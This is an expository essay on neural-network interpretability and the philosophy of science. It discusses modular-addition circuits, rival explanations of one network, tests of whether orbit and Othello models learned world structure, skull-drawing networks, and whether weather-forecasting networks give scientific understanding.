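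Later work suggests that the Clock and the Pizza may be two versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses the same constant-attention network and argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, the units for each frequency favour a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in all the sets. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly finds that the Pizza's internal arrangement is a flattened torus, and that networks trained on the task tend to develop a common pattern of output scores.

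These findings are compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results. Two networks can narrow down the answer by the same general strategy and still combine their inputs differently, as the 3 + 6 row shows. The number of algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

### Several explanations of one network

A harder problem arises when several explanations fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR with simple logic. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

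Méloux and colleagues tested the two main strategies for explaining a network. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret the circuit's parts. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of each one fitted the activations.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Researchers take part of the network's internal state from one input, insert it while the network is processing another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, each in several places.

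Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and the same way of simplifying but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places in the network. Disagreement about location may be less serious, because a network could contain two copies of an algorithm, but disagreement about the algorithm itself is a real problem for anyone who wants to know how the network works. Passing the test shows that an algorithm is a possible account, not that it is the only one.

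The result probably applies less strongly to modular addition. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a part that is either on or off can behave in only 16 ways, and different accounts will often agree by chance. The explanation from Nanda and colleagues predicts graded values along ten directions for all 12,769 input pairs, so a chance match is much less likely. But no one has checked every alternative for that network, and few people would have thought to test one of them, the Pizza, before Zhong and colleagues described it.

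Whether an explanation has to be unique depends partly on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any account that makes this possible. Someone who wants to understand how the network works may want more, and the paper discusses stricter criteria for that case.

### Three responses from 2026

One response is to say more precisely what a good explanation is. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, separate a network's syntax, meaning its parts and how they connect, from its semantics, meaning the functions that those parts compute. An interpretation then describes the network in human terms in two ways, once from its structure and once from its behaviour, and the two descriptions must agree:

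I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

The left side maps a part directly to its description, while the right side first maps the part to the function it computes and then maps that function to a description. If a researcher labels a group of units "cosine of the sum at frequency 14" because of where they are, the label has to match what the units compute.

Agreement alone would allow useless labels, since "a mathematical function" is true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each description to be detailed enough to rebuild what the part does, to within a chosen margin of error. They prefer the shortest description that meets this condition. Nanda and colleagues ran an informal version of the rebuilding test by replacing 433 units with formulas, and the network worked almost as well as before.

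Preferring short descriptions would eliminate some of the rival accounts that Méloux and colleagues found, but two accounts can be equally short. Length also depends on the language, since "cosine" is a short description only for someone who knows trigonometry. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter, and propose a measurable upper limit on it that a computer could reduce automatically. They also propose reorganizing a network into simpler parts without changing its function, because layers and units may not be the right parts to describe.

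Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks work the same way without first explaining how either one works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question. If the networks work the same way, variants of the first should resemble each other no more than they resemble variants of the second. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the networks can't be distinguished by this comparison.

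They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The four algorithms that sorted the list had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the two that counted. A graded score suits cases like the Clock and the Pizza, where a yes or no answer would hide either what the methods share or how they differ. However, the score measures only how similar two networks are, so someone still has to explain how one of them works.

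Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with what researchers conclude from each kind of evidence. They argue that researchers should treat their choice of a unit, direction or circuit as the relevant part as a hypothesis. A part can contain information that the network doesn't use, and researchers can show that the network needs a part without learning what it does. Even when they know what each part does, they don't have a mechanism until they work out how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to check which findings hold across networks and how much the results depend on the measurement method.

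In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a brain region stops a zebra finch's song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song, because the sudden change had also disrupted other circuits. Ablating a component of a neural network can instead understate its role, since later components sometimes compensate for the missing one. By these standards, the explanation of the modular addition network is unusually complete, because the researchers identified the parts, what they compute and how they fit together. Zhong and colleagues then showed experimentally which of those findings held for other networks. Both the Clock and the Pizza use circles, but only the Clock uses multiplication.

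### Other tasks and larger models

Even small changes to the task make this kind of analysis harder. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other operations from group theory, notes that Fourier transforms are elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) argues that some operations in modular arithmetic have no known formula to look for, and that their circuits would be difficult to analyze exactly. Nanda and colleagues studied a task whose mathematics was already understood, and they still needed a great deal of manual work. Even for modular addition, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) concluded that it was still challenging to fully understand how transformers and large language models do it.

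For language models, the best evidence concerns narrow tasks. In one, a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family. Sun and Toneva's scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. However, larger Pythia models use more components for the task, so only the algorithm would carry over, not the list of parts. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't say why.

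Choosing between John and Mary is a tiny fraction of what a language model does. Sun and Toneva point out that nobody can easily write down an algorithm for predicting the next word in general, so researchers don't know what algorithm to look for in the network, and a search for the responsible circuit might return the whole model. As a start, they compared GPT-2's next-word prediction with a simpler task, naming a word's part of speech. The two were more alike when GPT-2 was predicting closing brackets or the punctuation at the end of a sentence than when it was predicting words and punctuation in general. Russin and colleagues consider it an open question whether everything that large language models learn can be described briefly as an algorithm.

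## What accurate prediction shows about a network's internal structure

Nanda and colleagues could explain how their network adds because they worked out what its parts do. Scientists who use larger networks usually can't do that, but they can measure how well a network predicts. Even excellent predictions may not show that the network contains the structure of the system it predicts.

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference, the no-miracles argument. It holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. The talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* proposes a version for AI. The speaker had defended an earlier version as at least as plausible as the traditional argument, but came to doubt this and now bases the argument on a new concept, quasi-representation. Whether a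 successful network represents its target at all, as Sullivan argues, is a separate question from whether its parts match parts of the target.

### A network that groups the chemical elements

Jha and colleagues (2018) built the materials-science network that predicts a compound's formation enthalpy. They interpreted its early layers as grouping the chemical elements and its later layers as capturing interactions between them.

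Duede objects that the layered design doesn't support this reading, because function composition doesn't guarantee semantic composition. Suppose a network has to count the atoms in a molecule with h hydrogen atoms and o oxygen atoms. Its first layer could compute

u = 3h + 5o and v = h − o

and its second layer could compute (u + v)/4, which always equals h + o. For water, with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, u is 11, v is 1 and the answer is 3. The functions compose perfectly, but there are not 11 of anything in a water molecule, and no chemist would explain the total by combining the concepts u and v.

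Duede also argues that a single unit in a fully distributed network has no content of its own. The network's accuracy is no reason to expect otherwise, because ordinary training adjusts the network only to improve its final prediction.

In the 2025 revision of his paper, Duede concludes that there is in general no good reason to believe that networks encode "locally semantically decomposable" representations of their targets. A network can represent its target, but largely as a whole rather than through stable, local subrepresentations. Duede concluded in the 2023 version that networks are highly idealized models, but in the revision he treats that as a separate question.

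The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes the opposite view of layers, at least in image classifiers. In 2018, he argued that convolutional networks succeed because they form abstractions step by step, a process he calls transformational abstraction. One layer might detect an edge at a particular place, and the next might keep the information that an edge is nearby but drop its exact position. After many such steps, a unit can respond to a chair from any angle. If he is right, the order of the layers has a meaning, since each one discards more of the variation that doesn't matter to the category.

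Buckner's argument relies on the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights everywhere in an image and then pool the results. This design gives us a reason to expect them to abstract from position, even without inspecting a trained network. The enthalpy network's layers are fully connected, and nothing in that design favours abstraction from elements to interactions.

Nobody gave Jha and colleagues' network the periodic table, so it seems to have found the groups in the data, but there is a modest explanation for this. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride give off about 411 and 437 kilojoules per mole when they form, while silver chloride gives off about 127. An accurate network has to produce similar outputs for the first two, and it can easily do so by giving sodium and potassium similar activations. The groups would then reflect a real similarity in the energies,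 without later layers using anything like the concept of an alkali metal.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by changing the directions that separate the groups and checking whether the predictions go wrong in the way a chemist would expect. Duede's argument doesn't show that such an experiment would fail. The modular addition network was also distributed, with every number affecting many units, and it still had ten directions with stable contents. Duede argues that researchers have to do this work for each network, and that accurate prediction can't replace it.

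### A network that predicts orbits

In chemistry, it is hard to say exactly what the network should have learned. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because physicists know the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Kepler predicted the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits. Newton later explained that geometry with his law of gravitation, which also answered many questions unrelated to a planet's next position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

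A transformer with 109 million weights was trained to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, and their positions were recorded at intervals of a week or six months. On solar systems it had never seen, the transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

To find out what the network had learned, they gave it a new task. This relies on the idea of inductive bias. A small set of examples fits many different functions, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them over others. If the orbit network works with masses and distances, a little further training (fine-tuning) should be enough for it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which is

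F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, calling each sample a galaxy.

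| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues fitted a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from it in every sample, which shows that the search procedure works when there is a law to find.

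Vafa and colleagues claim that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This is weaker than claiming that the network stores five laws, which the five formulas don't show. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, small differences between samples can lead to very different formulas.

They also ran a broader test that doesn't depend on force. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. A network that worked with these quantities would tend to give similar answers for systems in similar states. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

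### Objections to the orbit experiment

One objection is that the network had no use for forces. The sun pulls a heavy planet harder than a light one, but the heavy planet also takes more force to move, so its mass cancels out:

acceleration = force / planet's mass = G × sun's mass / r²

A planet 1,000 times as heavy as another can follow the same orbit under 1,000 times the force. In the main simulations, the planets didn't affect each other and the sun barely moved. The planets' positions therefore contained almost no information about their masses, so even a physicist couldn't have worked out the force from them.

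Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. When they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, they included two true values from each test system. Masses stay the same throughout an orbit, so anyone who knows that force falls with the square of the distance can work out the other values from these two. If the force on a planet is 8 at distance 1, it is 2 at distance 2.

They also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that each body visibly moved the other. Symbolic regression returned m₁/eʳ, which is closer to the truth because the force grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance. But the formula leaves out the other mass, and its force shrinks at the wrong rate. Doubling the distance from 5 to 10 should divide the force by 4, but the formula divides it by about 148.

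Another objection is that a network might contain a structure without relying on it in a new task. Fine-tuning tests how a network learns, which is only indirect evidence of what it contains. For example, researchers trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello and were able to read the position of the pieces from the activations. Vafa and colleagues later trained five kinds of network on such lists, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. But after fine-tuning on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, the networks often gave different answers for identical boards.

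Both findings can be right. Vafa and colleagues point out that many descriptions of a game may be readable from the same activations, and that reading one doesn't show that the network uses it. Duede's doubt about the enthalpy network is likewise about whether the network uses what can be read from it. Vafa and colleagues' test has some practical value, because the networks that scored better on it tended to do better at new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

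Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks are better described as tracking which moves are legal than as tracking the board. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, the boards it produced often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the right legal moves, which is what its original task depended on.

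This doesn't mean that networks can't learn Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design, so the network had to learn only the force law and the masses of the bodies. This fits Kieval's view, also set out in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), that building theory into a network's architecture gives scientists better grounds for drawing conclusions from the network than accuracy alone does.

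### Two networks that draw the same skull

The orbit network failed when researchers gave it a new task, but testing may not expose every network that lacks the right structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that give effectively the same output for every input but work very differently inside.

Each network generates one picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so researchers can see what every unit contributes.

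The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site produced variations by making small random changes to the networks behind them. This process could produce a skull without anyone having to aim for one. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered one without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the usual method. It learned to match the first network's picture.

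In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones. Separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape and to its eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units are disorganized, and the picture becomes symmetric only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning and almost always broke the symmetry.

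Networks that differ in this way can still produce identical outputs. Suppose that in a simpler picture, the brightness at each point equals its distance from a vertical line through the middle. One network computes that distance once and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Another uses separate paths for the left and right sides, each with its own weight of 1.

| Network | Brightness 2 steps left | Brightness 2 steps right |
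|---|---|---|
| Either network, unchanged | 2 | 2 |
| Shared path, weight raised to 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate paths, right weight raised to 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The networks give the same output for every input, so no list of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. They differ only in what happens after someone changes a weight. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

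Kumar and colleagues call the internal organization of the trained skull network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the information behind one concept, such as symmetry, is split into separate pieces that handle different cases. It is entangled because features that ought to vary independently affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this organization in both large and small models. They expect it to matter most where training data are sparse, because a principle learned separately for each familiar case may not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

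### Is the comparison fair?

The most technical objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked at the wrong parts. Bau and colleagues had shown that rotating a layer can make readable units disappear without changing any prediction, so the trained network's skull might look orderly along other directions. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, because many units have fine, high-frequency patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and changed many weights together along random directions. The trained network's skull still lost its shape, while the evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways. The random weight changes are the more convincing check, because they don't depend on choosing the right units or directions.

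The two networks also have very different histories. In each generation, Picbreeder's users chose among images produced by altered networks. If small changes to a network usually ruined its picture, its descendants were less likely to survive. This selection favoured networks that responded to change in an orderly way, and nothing in the other network's training did. The other network was also trained on the correct colour of every pixel, so it could learn each side of the skull separately. These histories probably explain much of the difference between the networks, but they don't weaken the point about outputs, because neither history can be seen in the finished pictures.

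It does make the extension to other networks less certain. Nanda and colleagues also trained their network by gradient descent, but on only 30 per cent of the possible sums, and it learned one method that worked for nearly all of them. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent need not lead to fracture. They report similar results for two other pictures and for networks with ordinary ReLU units, but each of these networks still draws only a single image.

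Their evidence for language models is behavioural. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked it to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They infer that it used different procedures for objects and animals, though a single procedure that some words disrupt could produce the same errors. They add that such errors may disappear in larger models even if the fracture remains. The skull shows that this is possible, but it means that only evidence from inside those models, and not their right answers, could count against the hypothesis.

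### Features that scientists have no concept for

So far, the researchers have looked for structures they already understood, such as a group in the periodic table, a force or the symmetry of a face. Boge (2024) suggests in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that a network might instead track something real that nobody has a concept for.

Boge starts from a modest account of what it takes to have a concept. A dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog only as a threat, seems to have representations of those two dogs and the two roles, and to combine them in different ways. On this account, concepts are fairly stable, open to revision and usable when the thing itself is absent. Networks often perform as if they had concepts, but they also make mistakes that someone with the concept wouldn't make. Boge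 is therefore more cautious than Buckner and says that networks have functional concept proxies, substructures that give them some of the abilities that concepts give people.

A proxy can be misleading, as in the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious movements by his questioners. Researchers use his name for networks relying on cues that fail on new data. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem" is the reverse case, in which a network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset might develop proxies for features that do hold up on new data but that people can't recognize or even name. Scientists then wouldn't know why its predictions were right.

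Protein folding gives some idea of what this would be like. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold2 predicted about two thirds of the test structures to within the accuracy of experiments. Earlier that year, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit had written that AlphaFold2's predecessor improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. This shows a gap between prediction and understanding, but it doesn't show that an unknown concept explains the gap.

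Boge's suggestion makes negative results harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can only check for a structure specified in advance. A network that relied on a coherent quantity no physicist had thought of would fail a test for Newton's quantities, as would a network that relied on shortcuts. The Othello networks are a small example, since "boards with the same legal moves" is a valid category with no ordinary name, and Vafa and colleagues found it only because they thought to check for it. For the orbit network, shortcuts seem the better explanation, because a coherent alternative to Newton's quantities should have helped with at least some of the new tasks.

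The suggestion also depends on networks containing Boge's proxies, which are substructures with contents of their own. Duede sees no general reason to expect a network to have such substructures. Boge thinks the evidence makes it plausible that every network develops them, but he doesn't claim to prove it.

### What correct predictions require

Accurate prediction requires a network to keep inputs with different correct answers distinct in every layer, if each layer receives only the output of the one before. In such a network, two inputs that produce the same activations in any layer also produce the same prediction. The enthalpy network must therefore preserve some difference between sodium chloride and silver chloride, and an Othello network that always predicted exactly the legal moves would have to preserve every difference between boards that changes those moves.

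This result is weaker than the conclusion of the no-miracles argument. It doesn't require a network to preserve differences that never affect its answers, such as differences in a planet's mass in the main orbit simulations. It also doesn't require the network to handle similar cases in the same way, or to keep what it preserves in parts that anyone can read. More varied tests would require a network to preserve more differences, because more of them would affect its answers. The orbit network was tested on new solar systems from the same simulator as its training data, so its success was much less surprising than success on a new kind of problem would have been. But the skull networks agree on every input they can receive, so the differences in how they work appeared only when their weights were changed.

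## Weather-forecasting networks and understanding without decomposition

Vafa and colleagues could compare the orbit network with a law they already knew. Many scientists never make such a comparison, because they only need the predictions. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks whether people who use a network this way understand what it predicts. His main example is the weather.

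In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four variables, such as the air temperature two metres above the ground, on a global grid. Each network received the same kinds of data from two earlier times, plus information about topography and sunlight, and predicted the next two time steps. The team varied the random seeds to get an ensemble of 32 networks. According to Beisbart, the researchers used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

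Other groups have since closed that gap. Beisbart cites networks that Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, which outperformed traditional computer models. So the philosophical dispute no longer concerns whether learned weather models are accurate enough to take seriously.

### Why accurate forecasts may not give understanding

The argument against these networks has two premises and a conclusion:

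1. To understand a phenomenon through a model, a person has to grasp how the model's results depend on what it assumes about the phenomenon.
2. Nobody can grasp this for an ordinary trained network.
3. Trained networks therefore give people predictions without understanding.

The requirement to explain a model by its parts comes from the second premise. In Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon, people can see how the results depend on the assumptions by looking at one variable or equation at a time. A trained network usually has no parts that people can read this way. But the first premise doesn't require an explanation by parts, so the argument fails if people can grasp the dependence another way.

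The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a consistent explanation of it that fits the evidence and relies on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to people who can see some of its consequences without exact calculations. For example, a forecaster who knows that moist air cools as it rises can tell that wind blowing against a mountain range will probably bring rain to the windward side. Understanding in this sense is different from a feeling of insight, which people can also get from bad explanations.

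Alison Hills has a related account, on which someone who understands why it rained can follow the explanation, put it in their own words and work out what would have happened in a similar case, such as with drier air. On both accounts, understanding why something happened requires an explanation and the ability to use it.

Beisbart combines such accounts into five conditions. He applies them to what he calls the simple setting, in which a scientist knows how to train a network, runs it once and can interpret the output, but knows little about what happens in between.

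| To understand why a storm occurred, a person needs | What the network's user has |
|---|---|
| An explanation, which is an argument that leads to the storm and includes a law, cause, mechanism or unifying pattern | The network may contain one, but the user can't tell |
| An explanation that is correct in the main respects | Good forecasts are some evidence, if there is an explanation at all |
| To accept the explanation | The user can accept only that the network contains one |
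| A good reason to accept it | A record of good forecasts, which could also come from correlations |
| The ability to reason with it | The user can run the network again, but has no explanation to reason from |

The requirement for a good reason is the most disputable. Hills explicitly denies that understanding requires knowing that an explanation is right, and Beisbart adds the requirement because he finds it plausible. Dropping the requirement wouldn't help the network's user, who still wouldn't have an explanation.

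### What the network's forecast assumes

Beisbart looks for an explanation in the network by rewriting its forecast as an argument. The first premise is that temperature and pressure have certain values at noon. The second is that their values at six o'clock depend on the noon values in the way the network's function specifies. The conclusion is that they will have certain values at six o'clock.

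Everything the network has learned is in the middle step, which contains no explicit law, cause or mechanism. A traditional simulation also calculates later values from earlier ones, but its builders can say more about the middle step because they put the Navier–Stokes equations in it. These equations describe how fluids move and also explain flows unrelated to weather.

The network's function might amount to something similar. Beisbart claims only that training and running a network successfully doesn't show whether it has an explanation. He sums up the exceptions as "explanation in, explanation out". One example is the orbit network that Lemos and colleagues built around Newton's laws of motion.

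Storms pose a further difficulty because the network outputs a list of numbers, and a thunderstorm is a pattern that many different lists could contain. Most details of any one list are irrelevant to why there was a storm, and a good explanation leaves out such details. Beisbart's argument doesn't depend on this difficulty, which doesn't arise for a network that outputs the label "thunderstorm".

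He also denies that the main problem is opacity in Humphreys's sense. Modellers may lack analytic understanding of a climate model and still know that it contains the relevant laws. For the weather network, people lack a description of what it does in terms of air, heat and moisture.

This makes the demand much weaker than it first seemed. A true, general statement of which processes the network tracks and how it uses them could be enough, and a user wouldn't need to know what every unit does.

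Beisbart considers two ways a user might manage without such a statement. After many runs, a forecaster might learn to anticipate which conditions lead the network to predict a storm. Beisbart counts this as some objectual understanding (a grasp of how the aspects of a subject are connected), but not as understanding why the storm occurred. The forecaster could instead change the inputs and have the network compute the consequences. Beisbart objects that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together. This objection seems too strict, since meteorologists also need computers to draw most conclusions from the Navier–Stokes equations. His stronger objection is that the meteorologists have an explanation that the computer helps them apply, while the network's user may not have one.

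### Sullivan on the link between model and world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that critics of networks worry about the wrong thing, because link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is what limits understanding.

Schelling's model of segregation shows why this evidence matters. Everyone could see how the pieces on his board moved, but at first nobody had evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours cause segregation in real cities, so the model explained only how segregation could happen. About twenty years later, researchers found some limited evidence that they do. If researchers had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow, but it would not have explained segregation in any real city.

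This shows that a transparent model isn't enough for understanding. Sullivan argues that transparency isn't necessary either, because scientists often ignore how a computer carries out a step. For example, a climate model might need the factorial of 5, which is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can compute this by keeping a running product or by repeatedly reducing the problem to the factorial of a smaller number. Scientists can understand the climate without knowing which method the program used.

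The comparison is weaker for a whole trained network. People can ignore how a program computes factorials because they already know what a factorial is, but nobody has a similarly short description of the function the weather network computes. People know that the network approximates how the weather develops, but the weather's development is what they wanted to explain.

Beisbart also repeats an objection he made earlier with Räz, that Sullivan doesn't consider explanations of how things actually happen. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. Its success suggests that the records contain causes of disease or signs of those causes. But a doctor who sees only the prediction doesn't know why this patient is ill, and would at least have to find out which parts of the record led to the prediction.

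He also argues that strong evidence of a link between a model and a phenomenon may not explain the phenomenon. A long record of good forecasts is evidence that the weather network tracks real correlations in the atmosphere, but it doesn't explain why a particular storm formed.

Sullivan could answer that a forecast record isn't the evidence she means, because it doesn't connect causes in the model with causes in the world, as the evidence in the Schelling case has to. But then researchers have to know which causes or dependencies the network has picked up before they can look for evidence about them, so they need to know something about how it works.

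The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. In a later restatement, Sullivan emphasizes the higher-level features a model relies on over its inner details, and Beisbart also asks for a higher-level description. Sullivan says in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the required level of transparency rises with inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion. By that standard, researchers might need to know more about a network that warns of hurricanes than about one that predicts mild weather.

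Sullivan's reply concerns the weather as well as the network. It answers the demand to explain every part of the network, but not the demand for some account of what the network relies on.

### Learning from many runs

Researchers can sometimes find out what matters to a phenomenon without looking inside a model of it. Beisbart discusses Knüsel and Baumberger's study of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model predicted monthly changes in the Earth's average temperature from the factors that add energy to the atmosphere or remove energy from it. It reproduced the observed warming only when the researchers included the factors due to human activity.

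This is John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases differ in only one respect and the effect occurs in only one of them, that respect is at least part of the cause. The same procedure would work with a neural network, even if no one knew what the hidden units do. It goes further than the property descriptors in the school example, which describe associations, but it needs stronger assumptions.

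Inferring a factor's real effect by changing it in a model assumes that the model is right about how the result depends on the factor, and that changing the factor doesn't also change other causes. Suppose a researcher lowers the sea temperature in a weather network's input and the predicted storm disappears. In the real atmosphere, a cooler sea would also reduce evaporation. If the researcher leaves the humidity unchanged, the network predicts from a combination that may rarely occur. If humidity isn't among the inputs, the apparent effect of sea temperature may include the effect of moisture.

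Even when the method works, it identifies a cause without showing how the cause produces the effect. In the climate case, scientists already knew that physical laws connect greenhouse gases to warming. With only the random forest, they would have known one relevant factor but not the mechanism behind it.

Running a network many times can show how its results depend on the inputs, and with enough background knowledge, that can supply part of an explanation. Beisbart accepts that we can gain understanding of the world from a network this way, and says this is compatible with his argument, which concerns a single run. But it counts against the general conclusion that networks give prediction without understanding.

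The background knowledge can also come from another model. Beisbart describes a network that imitates simulations of how matter spread through the universe. Researchers can run it many times to find which starting values lead to the universe they observe. They have good reason to trust the answer because the network learned from simulations that contain the physics.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, defend this use of networks. They call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it works, and explainable if people can connect what they learn about its workings with scientific knowledge. A network that imitates a trusted simulation doesn't have to be very interpretable, because the simulation supplies most of the explanation. Physicists still have to check where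 the network fails to match the simulation.

They also claim that a model that nobody can even partly interpret or explain has little or no scientific value. This seems to rule out a network that gives good forecasts and nothing else. However, they suggest that something about any model with predictive value must be partly interpretable or explainable. If that is always true, their claim doesn't exclude any successful network, so we can't use it to tell which ones help people understand the weather.

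### Understanding a model and understanding what it models

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner challenge the argument's first premise. They are replying to the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that neuroscientists must choose between models that predict brain activity well and models that help them understand it. Crook and Kästner think she confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much people can learn from it.

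They imagine two people, Bob and Alice, who want to predict something that depends on five factors. Bob adds up two of them. Alice has an accurate model with all five, but she always forgets the last factor and sometimes mixes up the multipliers. With invented numbers, suppose the true rule is

0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.1e

and the factors are 4, 2, 10, 5 and 3. The right answer is 13.3. Bob adds a and b and gets 6. Alice leaves out e, swaps the first two multipliers and gets 13.2. Bob understands his model perfectly and Alice understands hers only in part, but she has the better grasp of what the models are about.

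The example shows that partly understanding a good model can be more useful than fully understanding a bad one, but not that people can do without knowledge of the parts. Alice knows roughly what four of her five factors contribute, whereas a user in Beisbart's simple setting has no such knowledge of the weather network. The example also measures only prediction, although Crook and Kästner say that understanding includes being able to answer a wide range of questions about a phenomenon and to say how to change it.

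A better example comes from research on working memory. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items during a delay. In some of the networks, connection strengths could also change briefly during the task. Both kinds performed well despite distractions, but the networks with changeable connections did better after losing some of their connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. These results gave some support to the hypothesis that such short-term changes help the brain remember.

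The researchers compared whole networks that differed in one known design feature, so they didn't have to work out what each trained unit did. Beucler and colleagues similarly compared convection networks with and without built-in conservation laws.

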